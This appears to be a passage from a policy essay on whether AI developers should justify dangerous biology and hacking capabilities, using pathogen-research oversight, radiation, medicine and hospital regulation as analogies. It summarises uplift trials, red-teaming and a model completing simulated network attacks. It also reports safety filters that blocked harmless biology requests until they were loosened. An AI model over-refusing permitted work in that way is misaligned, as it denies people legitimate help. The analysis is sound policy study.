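For a laboratory with ten staff, Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. That is over 30 million times less often than his critics' highest estimate. The three round numbers in his list (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000, and everything else accounts for a factor of about 400.

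In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said he had no data for the quarantine factor. They thought vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They also objected that the American infection rate already included many workers who had received vaccines and drugs, so he was counting some of that protection twice.

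His first step has a statistical problem too. If n years of records contain no instance of an event, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% he was trying to replace.

Multiplying the effects of the precautions together also assumes that they fail independently. But treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the accident. If staff miss one accident in ten, these two measures can cut the total risk by at most a factor of 10, even if they work perfectly the rest of the time. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which people took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. In such cases, the secure laboratory's precautions don't protect workers in the laboratory that receives the material.

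The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because so much of Fouchier's answer rests on factors that nobody had measured. But the top of their own range is 700 times the bottom. Gryphon Scientific, hired to settle the matter, later estimated the yearly chance that an accident in such research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. Its range was 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which is still a factor of 50. These estimates were for accidents, for which some records exist. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate because it depends on what malicious people decide to do. Most of the serious harm people expect from AI models' biology and hacking skills would come from deliberate misuse.

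The benefit and the risk can also depend on the same fact. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. But a main reason for the experiments was to learn which mutations make a flu virus dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if only a quarter of the viruses made this way would be dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms. Similarly, if an AI developer argues that its model's high test scores exaggerate the help the model gives to attackers, a reviewer should ask whether they also exaggerate the help it gives to everyone else.

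### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to keep the virology skill in a general-purpose model that anyone can use. The best alternative is the same model with virology filtered out. The skill would save an extra 200 lives a year by speeding up vaccine research, so B is 200. The disaster is an engineered outbreak that kills a million people, so H is 1,000,000.

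The reviewer can calculate the break-even probability, at which benefit and expected harm are equal:

P = B ÷ H = 200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.02% a year

| Extra chance of an outbreak each year | Expected deaths each year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 20 | Approve |
| 0.01% | 100 | Approve |
| 0.05% | 500 | Refuse |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | Refuse |

Reasonable experts could hold any of these four views, and experience would do little to show which is right. Even if the risk of an outbreak were 0.2% a year, there is a 99% chance that the skill would cause none in its first five years, so the company would probably have a clean record even if the approval was a mistake.

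The reviewer might do better to change the proposal than to keep arguing about P. Suppose the company offers the skill only to vetted laboratories. B falls slightly, to 180 lives, because some useful researchers don't get access. If vetting also makes misuse 20 times less likely, expected deaths fall to between 1 and 100 a year, which is less than the benefit across the whole range. The company and its critics could then agree to the new proposal while still disagreeing about the exact risk, as long as they both trust the vetting and the security of the weights.

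### Evidence on biology

The reviewer of a real model would first want to know how much it helps someone trying to do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

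This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

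*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger gain on computer-based tasks, where AI made novices about four times as accurate. It also found that the models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It is a newer analysis of the laboratory trial, based on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the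 others failed because they had chosen the wrong pieces, sometimes after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could easily find a larger effect, though better advice wouldn't necessarily raise everyone's success rate to 41%, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest.

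Novices may also be the wrong people to study, since a trained biologist needs much less help. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company later concluded that Mythos 5.1 still couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, that conclusion rests mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model and assess the quality of that help. Such exercises can reveal flaws in the advice, but not how often a real group would notice and correct them.

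Uplift alone doesn't determine P, because most people who could make a weapon never try. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experienced forecasters and experts to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if they assumed that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

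The difference is 0.4 percentage points. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would be 400 expected deaths a year, and a worse outbreak would raise the figure. But this estimate covers AI models in general, so any single release would account for only part of it. The forecasters also disagreed widely at first. The middle half of their answers for the basic risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, though the range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their forecasts of the trial itself weren't reassuring either, since the median was that 27% of the people with AI would finish.

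### Evidence on hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial for hacking, in which 157 people, half of them with help from AI, attempted three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Half of the people with AI also had a model refuse to answer, which wouldn't happen to a criminal with an unrestricted model.

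All the models in that trial were older than Claude Mythos Preview, which can do much more by itself. Every other model had failed all ten attempts at attacking Cooling Tower, one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Epoch also combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). These tests mostly measure the ability to write exploits, so they are mainly evidence about P.

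For B, the reviewer needs to know what the model does for defenders. Epoch counted the serious software flaws published by 21 organisations after Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in less than three weeks.

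These figures overstate B because they compare the model's results with the previous year's, not with what the best alternative could have achieved. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. With that much money, an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

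Epoch AI thinks the model helps defenders more by sorting flaws than by finding them. The working attacks the model writes help to weed out false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to repair first. So writing exploits, the dangerous half of the skill, has some benefit of its own, though it is unclear how much.

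A flaw also has to be fixed before anyone is safer, and Epoch's count covers flaws rather than repairs. Even after a company publishes a repair, a hospital that hasn't installed it may be worse off, because attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. A reviewer should therefore ask how quickly users install repairs. Epoch expects that if skills like these became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

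### Small benefits and large harms

The benefits of a capability are easy to overlook because they often go to millions of people in small amounts, while the harm falls on a few people all at once. If a filter gives a biology student a worse answer, she may be annoyed, but nobody will investigate.

Developers can measure some of these hidden losses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set Fable 5's filters cautiously at launch and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters sent questions on some topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms, but kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Much of the lost benefit therefore came from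 ordinary biology rather than the most dangerous subjects, so it shouldn't count towards B for virology.

Adding up small benefits can also be unfair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hacking skill saves 20 million programmers $10 worth of time each per year, or $200 million in total. It also leads to attacks on hospitals that kill an average of 15 people a year. A reviewer who values a life at $10 million would put the harm at $150 million and approve the skill, because the benefit is larger. The patients who die may have gained nothing from the skill, and they were not asked to accept the risk.

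Defenders of this kind of arithmetic can point out that societies already accept similar trade-offs, such as using lorries to deliver food even though they kill people every year. But nearly everyone who risks being hit by a lorry also eats the food, while the patients may get very little from faster programming. This is a good reason to keep T, the limit on tolerable harm, alongside the comparison with B. A developer would then have to show that the capability's benefits outweigh its risk and that the risk is below T, however much convenience the capability offers.

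### When a rival already has the capability

The companies' argument about rivals, that one more model adds little harm, is often true of a single release, but it can go badly wrong when several companies make it at once. In this invented example, three companies are about to release models with the same hacking skill:

| Models released | Chance of a major attack each year | Increase from the latest release |
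|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | |
| One | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| Two | 3.3% | 0.3 points |
| Three | 3.5% | 0.2 points |

Suppose the benefits of each release could justify an increase in risk of up to 0.5 points. A reviewer assessing the first model alone would refuse it. But if each of the three companies says the other two will release their models anyway, each can claim to add only 0.2 points, and all three models pass. Their claimed increases total 0.6 points, but together the models add 2.5.

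A reviewer could avoid this by counting only models that people can already use and ignoring predictions about what rivals will do. When several companies are close to the same capability, the reviewer could also judge them together, comparing the total benefit of releasing it with the total harm. The argument from rivals is most convincing when the rival model's weights are public, since nobody can take them back. If the rival runs its model on its own computers, a regulator can still ask that company to restrict it. Approving a second model would make that harder, because the first company could then cite the second model as a reason not to restrict its own.

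The reviewer should also check that the rival's model really is as capable. Epoch AI found that some people who rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as highly as Mythos Preview were using results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the tests were too easy to separate the two models. On harder tests, the version Anthropic gave to defenders was well ahead. A company that wanted its own model to look ordinary could deliberately choose easy tests.

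### Checking the benefits afterwards

Applicants have a strong incentive to promise large benefits, and reviewers rarely check later whether the work delivered them. The bird flu experiments are one of the few cases where someone did check. Supporters had said the results would help governments prepare for a pandemic. Three years after the dispute began, Lipsitch and Inglesby reported that the experiments had "no discernible influence" on preparations for H5N1. Countries that were stockpiling vaccines had started before the experiments.

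Supporters could reply that officials did use the results, since the CDC said it had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knows whether those viruses were more dangerous than others, or therefore whether the teams went to the right place. They also noted that the flu strain behind the 2009 pandemic, which killed more than 100,000 people, lacked one of the mutations that officials treat as a warning sign. Lipsitch and Inglesby were campaigning against the experiments, so they were not neutral, but supporters had no better evidence that the predictions worked.

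A regulator could require the developer to say in advance what benefit it expects, how to measure it and by when, and let the approval expire unless the developer reported the results. For a hacking model, a fair test would run the new model and an older one on the same software with the same budget, then count the serious flaws each model found that programmers later fixed. The difference would be a direct estimate of B, unaffected by the extra spending that makes the figures for Mythos Preview so hard to interpret.

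Vaccine research is harder to check because a good idea can take ten years to reach patients. The developer could report earlier signs, such as whether laboratories using the model found vaccine candidates that those using the narrower version missed. Some valuable work would still look like a failure at the first review, so a regulator might extend an approval once even without results. It should be more reluctant to extend it again, especially if the developer is still making the same promise.

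## Who reviews the case, and how past reviews have gone

Someone has to judge whether to believe a developer's case, including its stated purpose, its reasons for ruling out safer alternatives and its estimate of the benefits. Since 2017, the US government has designed three systems for reviewing similar cases for research on dangerous pathogens, though the one from 2024 never became established. Regulators of radiation, medicines and hospitals have also asked applicants to show a benefit or a need, in some cases for decades. Some reviewers hardly ever refused anyone, and others gave an applicant's competitors a good chance to keep it out of the market.

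### Three cases in five years

Under the 2017 framework, a scientist applied for a grant from an agency within HHS, usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and outside experts judged the science. The agency's staff then decided whether they could reasonably expect the project to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. If so, they referred it to a committee of government officials, who applied the eight criteria and advised the agency. The agency made the final decision.

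By January 2023 the committee had received three projects and found all three acceptable. Two were bird flu projects by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose earlier experiments had started the dispute in 2011. In the third case, NIH chose to pay for safer experiments instead. The government didn't announce the bird flu approvals, and the public learned of them from a report in *Science* in February 2019.

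Three cases are too few to show whether the committee was lenient. The number of referrals is more informative, because the eight criteria applied only to projects that the agency referred. By comparison, the 2014 pause affected 18 projects, though it used a different definition of which research it covered.

A grant to the research group EcoHealth Alliance shows how much depended on the referral. Part of the money paid for experiments in Wuhan on bat coronaviruses. NIH decided in advance that these fell outside the framework, because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people, so the committee never saw the project. As a precaution, NIH told the group to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice with a human protein in their cells became sicker from an altered virus than from the original. NIH said in 2021 that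 EcoHealth hadn't reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have turned into it.

In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had never explained what the framework meant by "reasonably anticipated", so staff might fail to refer projects that needed review. GAO also said that researchers, Congress and the public knew too little about who sat on the committee and how it reached its decisions. HHS seems to have been slow to disclose more, because three years later GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) again called on it to publish more about how it assesses and reduces risk.

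Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, wanted to replace the framework with a national policy, run by a new agency, that covered all relevant research regardless of who paid for it. In 2022, Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had carried out the government's 2016 risk assessment, had joined several colleagues in calling for a similar agency. Both proposals address the conflict of interest that arises when an agency that has just chosen a project as good science must decide whether to send it to a committee that might stop it.

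The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board outside the funding agencies, and the agencies would need the board's approval before funding high-risk work. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

### How the 2026 review works

The July 2026 policy moves the first decision from the agency to the scientist. A university scientist with a borderline project, such as swapping a gene of unclear role in a dangerous flu virus, would go through five steps:

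1. **Self-assessment.** Before applying for federal money, the scientist decides whether the project is in the banned category, the borderline one or neither, and signs a statement saying so.
2. **Institutional review.** The university has a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no stake in the project. The committee and the scientist write a first analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful.
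3. **Agency check.** The funding agency looks for dangerous projects that the university missed. If it is thinking of paying for this one, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category.
4. **Federal review.** A single body for the whole government studies the case and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. The agency then decides.
5. **Monitoring.** The university's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work ever looks as if it belongs in the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

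The federal body, which the policy calls an "independent third-party" one, is more independent of the applicant than of the government. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and they come from fields including microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. But the funding agencies set the body up, some of its members are officials, and its advice isn't binding.

Most reviews will end at the first step, because the scientist will declare that the project isn't dangerous. The federal body may audit up to 25% of these declarations each year, chosen at random. If scientists made 10,000 of them and 20 were wrong, auditing the full 25% would cover 2,500 declarations and include about five of the wrong ones. At two hours each, the audit would take 5,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three people. That isn't much, but the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none.

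A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the university's own. Contracts and grants must also include a statement that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, a law that allows triple damages.

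There is no similar penalty for being too cautious, so a university lawyer who isn't sure about a project has good reason to send it for review or advise the scientist to study something else. This should reduce the number of projects that reviewers miss, which was the main weakness of the old framework, but it could also overload the federal body with harmless ones.

### A ban instead of a test of need

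Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could approve an experiment that made a virus more dangerous if the experiment was important enough and had no safer equivalent. The 2026 review determines whether the experiment belongs in the banned category. If it does, the government won't fund it, however useful it might be. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya explained in a newspaper article, quoted by Nextgov, that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

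In effect, the government has weighed the benefits once for the whole category and concluded that they will never be large enough. A ban like this is cheaper than a series of reviews, and a persuasive scientist can't win an exception by promising a vaccine.

Benefits still count in the footnote to the definition and in the assessment of each borderline project. A little of the old test of need also survives, mostly as a way to get a faster review. An agency can request one, normally within 30 days, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the work is critical to national security. It can also request one for work that follows directly from a declared health or farming emergency and is "necessary" for an effective response.

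I expect arguments about need to return as arguments about risk. A scientist with an important project can no longer say that the benefits justify a substantial risk, so she will say that the risk isn't substantial. The reviewers may be tempted to agree if they think the work could save lives, and their decision will then look like a technical finding about a virus.

### The wait for the new system

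The government stopped existing projects long before it designed the new review. After the executive order of May 2025, NIH suspended funding for work that met the order's definition of dangerous research and said it would not accept requests for exceptions. The 2014 pause had allowed some exceptions.

The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. The suspension also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

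According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), these projects remain paused until the agencies have issued their guidance and the federal body exists. Counting from the policy's release on July 28, the body was due within 90 days, by October 26, and the guidance within 120 days, by November 25. It is unclear whether either deadline had been met by early December 2026. Universities have until January to set up their own committees, and a borderline proposal can't go to an agency until its university has procedures in place. Some scientists whose projects are paused have therefore waited about a year and a half without anyone judging their case.

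*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports other complaints from researchers. Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade, said the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

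The American Society for Microbiology says the banned categories are so broad that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should spend money on safer buildings and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asks in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill.

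Doran's question has a fairly good answer, since the old committee saw only three projects in five years. Segal's suggestion would make accidents less likely, but a safer building would not stop someone from misusing the published results. The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, because a vague rule can stop much more research than intended when a mistake can cost a university five years of funding.

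An AI regulator could make the same mistake by pausing models before deciding how to review them. It would do better to appoint the reviewers and publish the criteria before the duty takes effect.

### Radiation: one decision for a whole class

Radiation protection has a rule called "justification". The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, says that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Users of radiation must separately keep doses as low as they reasonably can and below legal limits.

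A low radiation dose isn't enough to justify an X-ray. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that let customers see their toes inside a new pair of shoes. Better shielding would have cut the dose, but there was still no good reason to X-ray a child's foot when an assistant could check the fit by pressing the end of the shoe with a thumb.

Britain applies the rule to classes of practice. Before anyone introduces a new class, the government must decide whether its economic, social or other benefits outweigh the harm it may do to health. The decision then covers everybody, so a company that makes smoke alarms containing a tiny amount of radioactive americium doesn't have to make its own case for them. Some classes are illegal, such as adding radioactive material to toys or cosmetics.

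New nuclear reactor designs count as new classes. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for a decision on several designs in 2008, and the government approved two of them, the EPR and the AP1000, in 2010. It approved a third, Hitachi's ABWR, in 2015. The test was easy to pass because a large plant can supply millions of homes, while regulators expect a new reactor to give any member of the public at most 0.3 millisieverts a year, about a ninth of the average person's dose from all sources.

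The test is also weaker than a test of need. The government doesn't have to show that reactors are the best option, even if an opponent argues that wind farms would produce the same electricity without the radiation. The International Commission says that finding the best alternative is usually beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities.

Two years is a long time to wait for an answer few people doubted, especially as each design then needs a separate safety assessment and each site needs a licence. Proposals for reforming British nuclear regulation have therefore included simplifying the justification step. One option is to justify power reactors as a broad class and leave the differences between designs to the safety regulators, who have to examine them anyway.

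Medicine combines class decisions with individual ones. Authorities accept that X-rays in general do more good than harm. Professional bodies then decide which procedures are worthwhile for which complaints, and a doctor decides whether this patient, who had a scan last month, needs another. An AI regulator could divide up the work in a similar way. The classes in this table are invented:

| Class of capability | Decision for the class | When a developer must file its own case |
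|---|---|---|
| Designing viruses that infect only bacteria | Justified | If it adds data on human viruses |
| Predicting how human flu escapes immunity, for vetted laboratories only | Justified with conditions | If it admits other users or publishes the weights |
| Turning flaws in well-protected systems into working attacks | None | Always |
| Designing a more contagious human virus | Not justified | Never, because the class is banned |

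A single decision for a whole class of models would save a lot of time, since ten developers of similar flu models wouldn't need ten reviews. But a reactor of an approved design produces about as much power in its tenth year as in its first, while AI models in the same class can become far more capable within months. So a class decision for AI should set an upper limit on measured ability and expire after a year or so unless the regulator renews it.

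### Norway's need clause for medicines

Most countries approve a medicine if it is safe, effective and well made. For most of the twentieth century, under a 1928 law, Norway also asked whether the country needed it. The authorities could reject a new medicine if those already on sale worked as well. A doctor could still apply for permission to use an unapproved medicine if they thought a particular patient needed it.

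The clause kept the market small. Norway had roughly 2,000 approved products towards the end, while some other western European countries had several times as many. Regulators used the clause to keep out near-copies of existing drugs and many combinations of antibiotics. In a 2019 article, the historians Bård Hobæk and Anne Kveim Lie partly credited the clause for Norway's low levels of antibiotic resistance. Its contribution is hard to measure because Norwegian doctors were also careful about which antibiotics they prescribed.

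Norway dropped the clause in the mid-1990s after joining the European Economic Area, whose rules don't let a country reject a medicine just because it already has enough. Trade law required the change, so it isn't evidence that the clause had failed.

It did have a serious weakness. Near-copies compete on price, and they sometimes turn out to be better than the original. Atorvastatin was the fifth drug of its type to reach the American market, and at ordinary doses it lowered cholesterol more than the earlier ones. Reviewers who saw only early trials might have decided that four were enough.

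A need clause for AI would strongly favour whichever company arrived first. If Anthropic already offered defenders a model that wrote attacks, a similar model from OpenAI would add little, and a reviewer might refuse it. There would then be fewer dangerous models, and fewer sets of weights to steal. But Anthropic would have a monopoly as a reward for building something dangerous first, which is a bad thing to encourage. A regulator could reduce this problem by making the first approval temporary and comparing all the models again when it expired.

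Norway's exception for individual patients would be worth copying. A laboratory with an unusual project could ask to use a restricted capability for that project alone, without the developer having to justify a wider release.

### Hospitals that must prove a need

In about 35 American states, a company that wants to build a hospital or buy certain expensive equipment first needs a "certificate of need". New York started the practice in 1964. A 1974 federal law pushed the other states to follow, and Congress repealed that law in 1986 after costs kept rising.

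The theory was that hospitals fill whatever beds they have, so extra beds lead to unnecessary treatment that insurers and taxpayers pay for. An applicant typically files forecasts of the local population and its illnesses, and state officials compare them with a plan for how many beds the area should have. Existing hospitals can usually object.

The results have been disappointing. David Salkever and Thomas Bice found in 1976 that the early laws slowed the growth in hospital beds but did not reduce total investment, because hospitals spent the money on equipment instead. Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found in 1998 that long-established programmes were associated with about 5% less spending on acute care per person, but no significant reduction in overall health spending. They also found no surge in spending in states that dropped the laws.

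The laws may also restrict supply. Thomas Stratmann and Christopher Koopman reported in 2016 that states with these laws had about 30% fewer hospitals per person. Their employer, the Mercatus Center, generally favours less regulation. States with the laws also differ from other states in many ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole gap.

Defenders of the laws say that surgeons do better when a few hospitals handle most of the difficult operations. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues found some support for this in 2002. Among older patients having heart bypass surgery, the odds of death were about a fifth higher in states without the laws. However, a 2006 study by Verdi DiSesa and colleagues found no clear difference in deaths.

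Who gets to object is the part most relevant to AI. LewisGale Medical Center in Virginia wanted to open an intensive care unit for newborns. Carilion Clinic, which ran the only such unit nearby, opposed the plan, and the state turned it down. Carilion may have had a fair point that the area had too few sick babies for two good units. But it also stood to lose patients, and officials had to rely partly on a competitor's view of whether competition was necessary. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department have both criticised the laws for this reason.

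AI companies would have the same incentive, but they are also among the few organisations that know enough to criticise each other's cases. A regulator could accept technical evidence from rivals, such as a test showing that a safer model does equally well, without letting them delay the decision or appeal against it. It should also ignore claims that the market already has enough models, because it is deciding whether a dangerous capability is worth its risk to the public, and a rival's lost sales aren't part of that risk.

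The early switch from beds to equipment is also a warning. If a regulator required a justification only for training on dangerous data, some developers would probably leave out the data and give the model a search tool that could find it.

### Secrets, staff and legal power

A reviewer can learn a good deal about a virus experiment by reading the plan, but reviewing an AI model requires testing it, preferably without its safeguards, and seeing the training data, the developer's own results and the list of approved customers. Developers keep much of this information secret for good commercial reasons, and some of it would help an attacker.

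The 2026 pathogen policy strikes a reasonable compromise between openness and secrecy. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies can share information with the federal body, which must publish a yearly report on its recommendations but leave out business secrets and anything that threatens security. An AI regulator could go further and publish each decision when it makes it, with the stated purpose, the conditions and the main reasons, while withholding the successful attacks and the details of the training data. The law would have to require publication, since GAO had to ask HHS twice to be more open.

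Staffing depends on how many cases arrive and how long each one takes:

cases under review at once = cases per year × length of a review in years

If developers filed 40 cases a year and each review took 90 days, the regulator would have about ten open at once (40 × 90/365). With four specialists on each, it would need around 40 people who understood both AI and either biology or computer security. The British government has hired such people for its AI Security Institute, but companies can pay them far more. Many reviewers would also expect to work for a developer one day, which might make them reluctant to reject developers' cases. Barring reviewers from joining a company for a year or two after reviewing its case would help, but it would make hiring even harder.

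Ninety days is also slow for AI. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released Mythos 5 by June, so a 90-day review of the first model would still have been running when the second came out. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, made a similar point about biology when she told the Senate that policy rarely moves as fast as science and that oversight therefore has to be flexible (Wolinetz, 2024). For AI, reviewers could start during training and follow the model as it develops, so that most of their work is done by the time the company wants a decision.

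A regulator would at least have fewer declarations to check than the pathogen body does. Thousands of laboratories work on microbes, but only a handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose models. The regulator could audit every claim that a new frontier model has no dangerous capability, instead of a quarter of them. It would have to audit a random sample of the claims about biology models, because small teams can build those models.

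The pathogen system's main penalty wouldn't work on these companies. Losing federal grants for five years could ruin a university department, but a company spending billions of investors' dollars would hardly notice. Even in biology, the policy does little to control private work. A university that takes federal money must report dangerous projects even when someone else funds them, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them may count against it if it later applies for federal money. The U.S. Government admits in the policy that stopping all such research would require a new law, and has asked a group of agencies to explore the options.

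A duty to justify dangerous AI capabilities would need that sort of law from the start. The law would have to let the regulator demand documents, test models before companies use them, and stop a release or a training run. It would also have to set penalties large enough to matter, such as fines that rise with a company's revenue. California's maximum penalty of a million dollars per violation would be trivial for a company about to release a model worth billions.

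## Who should carry the burden of proof

Reviewers will often finish a case without knowing whether a dangerous capability is worth its risk. The burden of proof then decides the outcome. On the same evidence, reviewers will refuse the capability if the developer carries the burden and approve it if the government does.

In law, the burden of production is the duty to produce evidence, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A law can assign the two burdens to different parties.

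### The same evidence, two answers

In the earlier example, a company wanted to keep the virology skill in its general-purpose model. The skill would save 200 lives a year, and four experts put the expected deaths from an engineered outbreak at 20, 100, 500 and 2,000 a year. Two of them would approve the skill and two would refuse it, and the reviewer finds both pairs equally convincing.

Suppose also that the law requires whoever carries the burden to make the reviewer at least 75% confident.

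| Reviewer's confidence that the skill is worth its risk | Developer carries the burden | Government carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 50% | Refuse | Approve |
| 10% | Refuse | Refuse |

If the law required 75% certainty, the burden of proof would decide every case in which the probability that a model is harmless falls between 25% and 75%, because neither side could meet the standard. The burden would matter in very few cases if the law required only 51%, and would decide nearly all of them if it required 95%. An argument about who carries the burden is therefore partly about how much proof to require. Requiring developers to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model is harmless would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that.

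Averaging the four estimates can replace a burden of proof only if someone can show how to weight them. Otherwise, the law still needs a rule for doubtful cases, because the choice of weights can change the decision. A reviewer who weighted the estimates equally would expect 655 deaths a year against 200 lives saved and say no. But a reviewer who gave the two optimists a weight of 45% each and the two pessimists 5% each would expect 179 deaths and say yes.

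Who carries the burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. If a company can proceed when there is little evidence, it has a reason not to run tests that might produce more.

### The case for putting it on developers

The developer has the model, the training data and the test results, and can order more tests. American patent law deals with a similar imbalance in access to evidence. The owner of a patented manufacturing process usually can't see inside a rival's factory, so once the owner makes a threshold showing, the rival has to prove that it used a different process. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes the same rule for copyright disputes over AI training, because only the developer has the records.

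This argument applies only to what the developer knows. Intelligence agencies know more than any AI company about who is trying to make a biological weapon, so it would be odd to make the company prove what terrorists are planning.

The developer also puts other people at risk without asking them. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, developers and manufacturers have to show that they have the risks under control. Passengers, for example, don't have to prove that a new airliner is unsafe. The comparison supports a duty to show that risks are under control, but not a duty to show need, because an aircraft maker doesn't have to show that the world needs another airliner. One reason to ask more of AI developers is that passengers choose to fly, whereas the victims of an engineered virus would have had no choice.

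Some mistakes are also permanent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, writes in *How to not build AGI* (Keep the Future Human) that a capability is very hard to roll back once it has spread. He adds that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it. *Why we should regulate AI before development* (Centre for Future Generations) calls for guarantees before a company builds a dangerous system, since thieves can steal an unreleased model.

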